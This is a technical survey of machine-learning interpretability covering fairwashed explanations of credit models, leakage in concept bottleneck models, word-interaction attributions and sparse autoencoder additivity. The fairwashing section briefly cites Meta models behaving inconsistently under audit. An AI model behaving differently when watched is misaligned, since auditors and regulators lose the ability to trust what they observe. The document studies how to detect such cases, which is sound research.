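Partial access leaves more doubt. The program in these tests, DiCE, searches at random and stops at the first change that works, so its results depend on its random settings. Hinns and colleagues ran it with and without the restriction on sensitive features, using each of 100 random settings, and averaged the number of changes over 500 people. With 25 of those settings, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes than the unrestricted ones. So an auditor who does not know the settings cannot tell from such averages whether someone has removed the sensitive explanations.

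In practice, it is almost impossible for people to detect fairwashing from only the explanations they received, unless they know that the model is a simple type. For example, a linear model cannot favour higher incomes for some applicants and lower incomes for others, so two explanations that together implied this could not both be true of it.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely less on detecting selection afterwards and more on standard procedures that others can reproduce. A narrow suspicion is easier to check directly. An auditor who can run the bank's model can change Alice's gender, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. This test would detect a model that uses gender directly, but not one that infers it from other features.

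Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue more generally that explanations fitted to a finished model can never certify that its reasoning is fair. A model can give two groups equal results and still penalise debt more heavily in one of them, and they argue that determining whether it does so requires assumptions about causes as well as observed data. This is a good reason not to accept a clean explanation as proof of fairness. An explanation that points to gender or race is still worth investigating, although it can also be wrong, as Rudin argued about ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS.

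### Known cases and legal duties

These studies are research demonstrations, mostly on public datasets, and none reports a company caught using a fairwashed explanation. Lafargue and colleagues mention two real parallels, Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and inconsistent behaviour by Meta's models under audit. The Volkswagen case shows that a large company will cheat a technical test when enough money is at stake, but it did not involve explanations. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that fairwashing is rare, since a successful case would stay hidden. But a company that doesn't have to explain its model has little reason to fake an explanation.

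In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues saw a loophole in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, because they read it as giving people a right to an explanation without defining what counts as a valid one. Xin and colleagues note that people still dispute whether the regulation contains such a right. The EU's Court of Justice has since given a clearer answer, holding in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The case concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check.

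American credit law has a similar requirement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. A lender that took its reasons from a surrogate that made its model look fair would break this rule if the surrogate used factors that the model did not.

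Accuracy in this sense still leaves lenders a lot of choice, because the commentary does not require any one method for selecting the main reasons behind a credit score. If a model rejects someone only because low income and heavy debts occur together, the lender could name income, debts or both, and each answer would name only factors it considered. A rule about accuracy would not clearly forbid the bank's explanation to Alice either, because it was true. European law does not require a model simple enough to make such choices unnecessary. Hinns and colleagues point out that the data protection regulation and the EU's AI Act both call for transparency without restricting the kind of model a company may use.

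In its guidance, the national association of US insurance regulators expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to supply plots of how each feature relates to the predicted outcome, and a rational explanation of each relationship. Partial dependence plots are a common way to show these relationships, and Xin and colleagues flattened one for driver's age. A regulator who received that plot would need the individual curves, or the prices that real drivers of different ages pay, to find out that age still mattered.

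## Concept layers that carry more than their labels say

An additive explanation works best when each input means something to the reader, as income and age do. For a photograph, a list of contributions from thousands of pixels would explain very little. A concept bottleneck model deals with this by first predicting named concepts and then basing its final prediction on those concepts alone.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses the grading of arthritis from knee X-rays as an example. A network, g, estimates concepts such as bone spurs, and a second part, f, turns the estimates into a grade. The second part is often linear:

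score = b + w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + wₖĉₖ,

where ĉᵢ is the model's value for concept i, usually between 0 and 1. A doctor can read this sum like the lender's table of contributions. If the model has overlooked a bone spur, the doctor can also set that value to 1 and get a new grade. The original models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, so this transparency seemed to cost almost nothing. But it depends on an assumption that the value for bone spurs tells f about bone spurs and nothing else.

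### How a concept value can hold other information

The training labels mark each concept as present or absent, but the model gives each concept a graded value. Values of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "present", so the difference between them can carry other information. Joint training adjusts g and f together to reduce a weighted sum of the concept errors and the final prediction error. It will therefore shift a concept value slightly if doing so helps the final prediction more than it harms the concept prediction.

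*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which apply to both cats and dogs. The network can still make "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the last layer can compare the two values to tell cats from dogs. This is leakage, in which concept values contain information about the target that the true concepts lack.

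Leakage can also hide an interaction. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of concepts A and B, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is present, and an additive model predicts 1 when its total is positive. If the model uses the true concepts, its totals for "neither" and "both" add up to the same number as its totals for "A only" and "B only". To match XOR, the first two totals would have to be at most zero and the other two positive, which is impossible, so the best additive rule gets three of the four combinations right.

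But g sees the whole image, so its value for A can depend on whether B is present.

| Concepts present | Correct label | Value for A | Value for B | Total: 0.3 − A + B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | +1.3 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |

Every concept value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model gets every concept and label right. Someone reading the weights would conclude that A counts against the label and B counts in favour of it, but if the four combinations are equally common, neither concept has any effect on its own. The interaction is now inside g, so it isn't visible in the sum.

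A careful reader might notice that some of these values look oddly uncertain. With a linear last layer and values between 0 and 1, at least one value must be more than a third away from the truth for this to work. This clue disappears if the model passes on log-odds, which can take any value. Multiplying each value's signed distance from 0.5 by 50 gives log-odds of ±5 or ±25. The weights −1 and +1 still work with a baseline of 15, and the model now appears more than 99 per cent certain of every concept.

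### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on 36,369 knee X-rays using only one of ten clinical concepts at a time. They compared each of these jointly trained models with one that received the true value of the same concept. The models given true values had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 on the severity scale, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 achieved with all ten concepts. Their errors varied little with the choice of concept, so the single value each model used must have contained much more information than the concept itself.

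Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training. One alternative, sequential training, fits g to the concept labels alone and then fits f to g's outputs. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this doesn't prevent leakage either. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", in a dataset with every 4 and 5 removed. Both concepts were always absent, so a model given their true values could only guess, and would be right 50 per cent of the time. The sequential model got 69 per cent right. Its value for "is a 4" still varied with how closely a digit resembled a 4, which helped to separate odd digits from even ones.

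They also tested a missing concept. The label was 1 when at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two. Those two concepts alone allow at most 75 per cent accuracy, because the third decides the label whenever they differ. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent. Giving it a spare, unlabelled value for the third concept did not stop the other two from carrying extra information. In another test, making the concept representations uncorrelated did not prevent this either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as the penalised curves did earlier.

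Havasi and colleagues compared several designs on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. In their "hard" models, f receives only a yes or no for each concept.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, concept errors weighted 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint training, concept errors weighted 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
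| Hard concepts, each predicted using the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The second model almost never got all 112 concepts right for a bird but still identified the species four times in five, so its list of concepts can't have been the basis for its predictions. This holds even though getting every concept right at once is a strict test and a weight of 0.01 makes errors likely.

The hard models nearly matched the leaky ones in accuracy, but closing the leak was only one of the changes. Their last part was also a small neural network instead of a linear model. The network can use combinations of concepts, so a reader can no longer add up each concept's separate contribution. Predicting concepts in sequence also made each pass through the training data about seven times slower on a second dataset, of hospital records.

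### Why a true correction can make the prediction worse

In the XOR example, an image with both concepts has the values 1.0 and 0.6, and the model correctly predicts 0. If a user sees that B is definitely present and raises its value from 0.6 to 1, the total rises from −0.1 to +0.3 and the model wrongly predicts 1. The user's correction was accurate, but it overwrote the value that encoded the interaction. If we set both concepts to their true values for every combination, accuracy falls from 100 to 25 per cent.

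Correcting concepts therefore tests for leakage. When Havasi and colleagues supplied true concepts, their jointly trained models got worse, while the hard models improved. Missing concepts could not explain this, because the concepts in both datasets contained all the information about the label that the inputs did. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) also found that correcting many concepts could increase an ordinary concept model's error.

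### Measuring leakage

Corrections show the damage that leakage does, but not how much information has leaked. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a score called concept-to-label leakage, which for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

Here cᵢ is the true concept and ĉᵢ is the model's value for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the XOR example, with the four combinations equally common, knowing the true value of A alone does not help predict the label. But the model's value for A is different in each of the four cases, so it determines the label and the score is 1, the maximum.

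The score checks one concept at a time, so, like single-feature explanations, it can miss information that only a combination of concepts carries. Suppose the values for "fur" and "tail" both rise and fall with the quality of the photograph, and only the difference between them separates cats from dogs. Either value alone would barely help predict the species, so both scores would be close to zero, even though the two values together identify it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a score for the whole concept layer, based on how much better the learned concepts predict the label than the true ones do. It describes a model that stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male".

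A low score can also mean that the model ignores its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept model scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored lower only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Mutual information also has to be estimated when the values are graded. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

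*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simpler check that shuffles the concepts so that their names no longer fit. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent with ten classes. A popular type of model that learns concepts without human labels stayed well above chance, because its last layer could predict the class from the graded values whatever their names were.

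### Removing leakage and what it costs

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty for anything in a concept value that the true concept can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the value towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and adds noise that blurs small differences. To test the method, they left some known attributes out of the concept lists. The leakage columns show the share of uncertainty about these attributes that the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

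| Task | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strictest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal species | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

They argue that the loss of accuracy is not a defect, because the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concepts. This is convincing for the object shapes, where the listed concepts contain little information about shape and nearly all the ordinary model's success depended on leakage. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any leakage. A lighter penalty kept 92.7 per cent accuracy on the shapes but left leakage of 10.7 per cent.

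In the XOR example, the penalty would push each value towards its true concept, and a linear last layer would then get at most three of the four combinations right. A and B determine the label exactly, so the concept list needs no additions. Adding an explicit pair term to the last layer would restore full accuracy and show the interaction to the reader.

### Whether some leakage is harmless

More often, the concept list is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a useful model then needs some leakage, which can be benign under two conditions. The model must retain the information about the label that the named concepts lack. It must also keep the information about each named concept in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, training penalizes the prediction error that remains after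 all the concepts are set to their true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird species with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage got 47.6 per cent right. A hybrid model, which added 500 unlabelled values to the concepts, got 73.3 per cent right and predicted the concepts about as well. Correcting its concepts still improved its predictions. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both models, nearly as many as in two leak-free models trained from different starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks why anyone would call one model interpretable and not the other, since the leak-free model also explains only what its concepts cover.

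One answer is that the leak-free model's explanation covers its whole calculation, even though the model is often wrong about the bird, while the hybrid's concepts may leave out the part that decided the case. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't rule this out, because hundreds of small contributions can add up to a large one, and the extra values raised accuracy by 26 points. Keeping the extra information separate at least makes it measurable. Havasi and colleagues proposed a similar side-channel, with a completeness score that estimates what share of the available information about the label the named concepts contain. This score is 1 for XOR, so it can show that concepts are missing but not that a sum is the wrong way to combine them.

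Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a true correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when the first condition holds almost exactly and the second holds exactly. The extra values stay fixed when a user changes a concept, so the last layer may receive a combination that didn't occur in training.

They also object that users rarely correct every concept. They trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly, but 91.2 per cent of the sequences were at some stage worse than no correction. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. This lowered the share to 51.4 per cent and reduced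 species accuracy only from 78.2 to 78.1 per cent. The harm at the worst stage was small on average and fell by 93 per cent with the new penalty. But these are averages over many images, so a user can't infer from them whether correcting one concept in a particular image will help.

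## How nearly a language model's behaviour is a sum of separate effects

Most language models have no layer of named concepts, so researchers explain them by scoring each word of the input or each feature found inside the network. Readers tend to treat the output as the sum of these scores. We can test how far this is justified by removing words or features in many combinations and checking how well a sum of separate effects predicts the results.

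### What one score per word hides

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A classifier scores the sentence as positive, but the score turns negative if we hide "never". Additive methods nevertheless give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", as if each word were positive on its own.

Some invented scores show how this happens.

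| Words left visible | Score (positive means praise) |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | +1 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| Both | +3 |

Adding "never" lowers the score by 2 if it comes first and raises it by 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +1.5. The Shapley value of "fails", calculated the same way, is +0.5. Removing "fails" from the sentence lowers the score by 4 and makes it negative, whereas a reader would expect a drop of 0.5 from the Shapley value.

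If we give the four rows equal weight and split the scores into pure effects, as in the AND and OR examples, the interaction accounts for 83 per cent of the variance, so a sum of single-word effects can explain at most 17 per cent.

Numbers can have the same problem as negated words. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) studied a small network that adds integers and found that most of a negative number's score came from its interaction with the minus sign.

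### Finding the few interactions that matter

The usual interaction indices have to consider every possible group of words and become impractical beyond about 20 words. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few groups matter and that these groups are small. It looks for the largest pure effects in four steps:

1. Hide many different selections of words and record the model's output for each. The selections follow a design that lets the program combine the effects of all possible groups into a manageable number of totals.
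2. Look for totals that contain only one large effect. There should be many of these if most effects are close to zero.
3. Repeat the measurements after switching a fixed list of words between hidden and visible. This reverses the sign of a group's effect if the list contains an odd number of the group's words. After several such lists, the pattern of signs identifies the group. SPEX reads the pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing noisy digital messages, because smaller effects can disturb some of the signs.
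4. Subtract each effect found from all the totals that include it, which may expose others, and continue until no more appear.

For a review of 100 to 200 words, this takes about 31,000 runs of the model. Kang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 10,000 new random selections of words from each text. The table gives the share of the variance in the model's output that each explanation predicted. LIME was among the best additive methods.

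| Input | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions that require counting or sorting, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |

A sum of single-word effects therefore explains well over half of the classifier's response to film reviews, but much less of how a language model answers questions about short texts. In reviews of 32 to 63 words, a method that scored single words and pairs explained 90 per cent of the variance, so pairs account for most of what single words leave unexplained. For the longest reviews, even SPEX left 29 per cent of the variance unexplained.

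Shapley values did far worse on this test. For reviews of 32 to 63 words they scored −0.25, which is worse than always predicting the average. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, this is partly because Shapley values are meant to divide up one output, not to predict others. The test also hides about half of the words at random, so all these figures describe how models respond to incomplete text, which may differ from how they respond to ordinary sentences.

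*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong answer 92 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the word "trolley", which occurs twice, but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference.

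SPEX found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the errors almost disappeared. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar form of the dilemma. But replacing four words changes the prompt more than replacing one or two, so a fairer test would also replace other groups of four words and compare the results.

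### A cheaper search, and where it is weakest

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs about tenfold by using the fact that when a group of features has a large effect, the smaller groups within it usually do too. When they dropped one feature at a time from the largest interactions in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, more than 80 per cent of the resulting groups were also among the largest effects.

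Boosted trees are good at finding nested groups like these, because each split in a tree builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random selections of words, fits boosted trees to its outputs, and calculates the pure effects from the trees. Keeping only about 200 of these effects barely reduced fidelity. Across four datasets, the explanations were roughly 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than additive ones.

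Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do worse when large groups matter but their smaller parts do not. The game with two matching coins is an extreme case because a tree has no useful first split. ProxySPEX is therefore least reliable for the interactions that are least visible in single scores.

### Interactions that change when the answer does not

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, used word interactions to study why trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer. In one example, a model had to say which of chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the text around the question switched its answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay",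 "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

When such a change in wording altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7 per cent kept the same sign and a similar size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions reversed sign or at least doubled or halved in size. An explanation based on one wording may therefore fail for another with the same meaning.

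Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found four things that reduced sensitivity: supervised fine-tuning, larger size, worked examples in the prompt, and using the whole network for every word instead of only selected parts. All four mainly stabilised interactions between small numbers of words.

Some of the instability may come from how an interaction is defined. In its basic form, a four-word interaction adds and subtracts the model's outputs for all 16 subsets of those words. If each output shifted independently by about 0.1, the interaction would typically shift by about 0.4. Kang and colleagues warn that interactions of this type can amplify small variations, which is partly why they chose a different type for SPEX. The amplification grows with the number of words in the group, which could help explain why Qin and colleagues found that the largest groups were the most sensitive.

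They also cite a theorem that their interactions reproduce the model's output for every selection of words. The theorem holds for any function, because there are as many interactions as selections, so it does not show that the model calculates its answer this way. Their better evidence is that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions reproduced the outputs almost as well as the full set.

### Features that add up to an activation

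Explanations of a model's internal workings need a different set of parts. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) by a long list of numbers, called an activation. Single numbers in this list seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activation as a sum:

activation ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

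Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each z is the strength of one feature for the current token. Almost all the strengths are zero. In one typical setting for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the activation has 768 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. One feature may respond to coffee and tea, and another to surgery.

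The formula is additive, but it describes only the activation. Later layers transform the activation non-linearly, so the features' effects on the model's behaviour need not add. Suppose two features each add 1 to a quantity t that is otherwise 0, and a later layer outputs t − 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. Either feature alone leaves the output at 0, while both together raise it to 1, so the output is the AND of the two features even though their contributions to t add exactly.

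### The additivity residual for two features

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how far a model's behaviour departs from a sum of single-feature effects. Its additivity residual is the share of the variance in behaviour, over all combinations of features, that the best such sum leaves unexplained. The residual is 0 if the effects are perfectly additive and 1 if single features explain none of the variance.

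For two features, let g₀ be the output with neither feature, g₁ and g₂ the outputs with one of them, and g₁₂ the output with both. If all four cases are equally common, we calculate

A = g₁₂ + g₁ − g₂ − g₀
B = g₁₂ + g₂ − g₁ − g₀
D = g₁₂ − g₁ − g₂ + g₀

and the residual is D²/(A² + B² + D²). A and B represent the two main effects, and D represents the interaction. For AND, all three equal 1, so the residual is one third. For the film review, they are 3, 1 and 7, which gives 49/59, or the 0.83 calculated earlier.

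The error can be noticeable even when the residual is small. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 2 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 4 with both. The joint effect of 4 is a third larger than 3, the sum of the separate effects. But A is 5, B is 3 and D is 1, so the residual is only 1/35, or about 0.03.

### Removing features from three language models

Ma and colleagues tested three fairly small open models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, on six simple behaviours. For each prompt, they selected the 16 strongest features at one token and one layer. They then removed the contributions of some of these features, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and ran the later layers. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer, such as the right form of a verb, or in one case the raw score of the correct word.

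Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets, and the researchers sampled 384 of them for each prompt. They fitted an additive formula to 256 of the sampled subsets and used the other 128 to calculate the residual. The table gives the median over 1,000 prompts.

| Behaviour | Gemma, layer 22 | Mistral, layer 24 | Llama, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
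| Making a verb agree with its subject | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Completing a factual statement | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Naming the person who receives something | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing two numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

An additive formula explained between 92 and 98 per cent of the variance in a typical prompt. The median residual was positive in all 57 settings, which included other layers and four smaller models. We would expect this of any non-linear network, so the size of the residuals is more informative than their sign.

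The additive formulas also ranked the subsets well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the mean to 0.996 and improved the correlation in every combination. When the formulas were used to pick the subset with the strongest response, the additive formula's choice fell short of the best by an average of 2.7 per cent of the range of outputs, and the pair formula's choice by 0.5 per cent. The same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms did not work as well as the pair terms.

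### Learned features and random mixtures

The later layers might respond almost additively to any set of directions, in which case these results would not depend on the autoencoder. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same total and covered the same directions. The learned features had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. The difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.065 against 0.066 for comparing numbers in Mistral.

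The random mixtures' residuals were all below 0.18, so much of the additivity does not depend on having found the right features. The comparison may also favour the learned features. Removing some of them leaves each feature at either zero or its original strength, whereas removing some of the random mixtures usually leaves about a third of the original features with a negative strength or one higher than the model had produced. The average size of the change is the same in both cases, but the later layers may respond less additively to these unusual activations.

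### What a small residual does not guarantee

Researchers often measure features one at a time and add up the effects, but the additivity residual does not measure the error of that sum. Suppose each of 16 features raises the output by 1 on its own, and each pair adds a further 0.2 when both are present. The residual is only 0.012, yet all 16 features together raise the output by 40, while their separate effects add up to 16. Removing any one feature from the full set lowers the output by 4, so adding up the 16 removals gives an estimate of 64.

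The best additive formula avoids both errors by using each feature's average effect over many combinations, here 2.5. So an accurate sum may exist, but finding it requires testing features together.

The experiment also covers only part of each activation. The unselected features and the autoencoder's reconstruction error stay in place throughout, so the activation matches the model's original when all 16 selected features are present. The low residuals therefore do not show that summing the effects of every feature in the dictionary would predict the model's behaviour. In a smaller Gemma model, increasing the number of selected features from 6 to 20 raised the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers, and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying.

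The result also depends on the choice of subsets. Each subset keeps about half of the 16 features, a much larger change than removing one or two. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. Smooth functions typically behave this way because they are closer to linear over short distances.

An autoencoder's accuracy at reconstructing activations was a poor predictor of additivity. Across six autoencoders for one layer, reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with how often the additive formula got the direction of a change wrong. The additivity residual had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with these mistakes, but part of that correlation arises because both measures come from the same fitted formula.

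### Whether interactions increase with depth

The low residuals in the table also depend on the layer. In Mistral, the residual for factual statements was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. The residual fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons; the exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. Random mixtures showed a similar fall, probably partly because fewer layers remain to combine the effects. Layer 21 was a favourable choice for Llama, because all four behaviours that the researchers also measured at layer 27 had higher residuals at layer 27.

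Butler and colleagues found the opposite trend in the same Llama model. In three groups of layers, they switched off random sets of attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. In the first three layers, the heads had mostly separate effects on the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions, mainly between heads in the same layer, mattered more in the middle layers and the last three.

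The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Switching off a head affects every token, while Ma and colleagues changed one token's activation. One study also measured the share of questions answered correctly, and the other preferences on single prompts. Neither supports a general rule about which layers of a language model are additive.

### Combining steering directions

Researchers can also steer a model with an autoencoder's features by adding a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs. Ma and colleagues took 16 directions that another team had published for improving Llama's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They tried 1,024 combinations of these directions and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions.

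| Formula | Additivity residual, or what remains after adding pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single directions | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Single directions and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Single effects explained little more than a third of the variance. Adding pair terms helped considerably, but 39 per cent of the variance remained unexplained. Someone who tested each direction separately and combined the best ones could therefore get a poor result.

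Several differences from the earlier experiment could explain the higher residual. The 16 directions act at 16 different layers, so those added early change the activations that later ones modify. Steering also adds to the activations, whereas the earlier test removed part of them. Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, so one direction may raise the correct option's score without affecting accuracy until a second direction raises it above the score of the leading wrong option. The residual is also a share of the variance, so it can be large even when all the combinations have similar accuracy. Because these conditions all changed at once, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

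The figures are also imprecise. A smaller sample of 384 combinations gave a residual of 0.78 for 16 directions, and only 0.26 for six. Within single subjects, adding pair terms made predictions worse in 5 of 14 cases, including law, where the unexplained share rose from 0.77 to 0.93. The directions may still interact in law. The pair formula has 137 coefficients, and fitting them to 512 combinations adds error that can outweigh the benefit of the pair terms when each subject has only 100 questions.

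### Putting interactions into the dictionary

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) questions whether even the activation is a simple sum of features. When a text mentions Starbucks, an ordinary autoencoder can add its features for "star" and "coffee", but the same sum would describe a text about a star and some coffee. It can instead learn a separate feature for Starbucks. The sum is then accurate, but it no longer shows how the meaning arises from simpler parts. An additive explanation can therefore leave out an interaction by treating the combination as a new part, and different feature dictionaries may do this for different combinations.

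PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the reconstruction:

activation ≈ b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ.

The subscripted a, b and c are directions for single features, pairs and triples respectively, and λ₂ and λ₃ control the strength of the added terms. A pair term is active only when both of its features are. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn separately. PolySAE therefore builds all the pair directions from a small set of shared directions, typically 64, so the new terms add about 3 per cent to the autoencoder's size for GPT-2 Small.

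With λ₂ and λ₃ set to zero, PolySAE is an ordinary autoencoder without interaction terms. If interactions were important for describing activations, we would expect PolySAE to reconstruct activations more accurately than the ordinary autoencoder. In 12 comparisons across four language models, its error was lower in only three, the same to the displayed precision in two, and slightly higher in seven. These results provide no evidence that interaction terms were needed to describe the activations.

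Koromilas and colleagues found that PolySAE's best single feature identified properties such as a text's language or topic better than the best single feature of an ordinary autoencoder, scoring about 8 points higher on average on a scale of 0 to 100. With five features instead of one, the advantage shrank to between 5 and 6 points, and one version on Gemma-2 2B scored 7 points lower than the ordinary autoencoder. The researchers suggest that the interaction terms absorb variation due to context, which leaves the single features with clearer meanings.

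Some interactions clearly make sense. For example, the pairing of "surgery" with a feature for transgender topics is active in text about gender reassignment. But when GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 pairs on how well they matched the combined meaning of their features, only 12 per cent scored above 0.9.

Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts. For 21 of them, PolySAE's directions made the intended word more likely than an ordinary autoencoder's did. When steered with the features for Canada and oil, for example, the model named the Keystone XL pipeline. But the researchers always added the two single-feature directions without the pair term. The success came from a sum, so the test did not show whether the learned interactions can steer a model.

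## Simplified accounts of a network that fail on new inputs

Researchers often explain how a network reaches its answers by replacing part of it with something simpler and checking whether the outputs stay the same. If they do, the simpler part serves as the explanation. But this part is a surrogate fitted inside the network, and it can fail on inputs unlike those used for the check, just as the additive formula for the area of a square field fails when the field isn't square.

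### Matching brackets with a simplified layer

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified accounts of a network fail on new inputs, using small language models that learned to close brackets. The training text had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first of each model's two layers estimated the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

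The second layer finds this bracket by attention. Each position has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and information moves from one position to another when the query of one matches the key of the other. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
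- They let each position take information only from its single best match.

The first two methods depend on a sample of training text, but the third does not.

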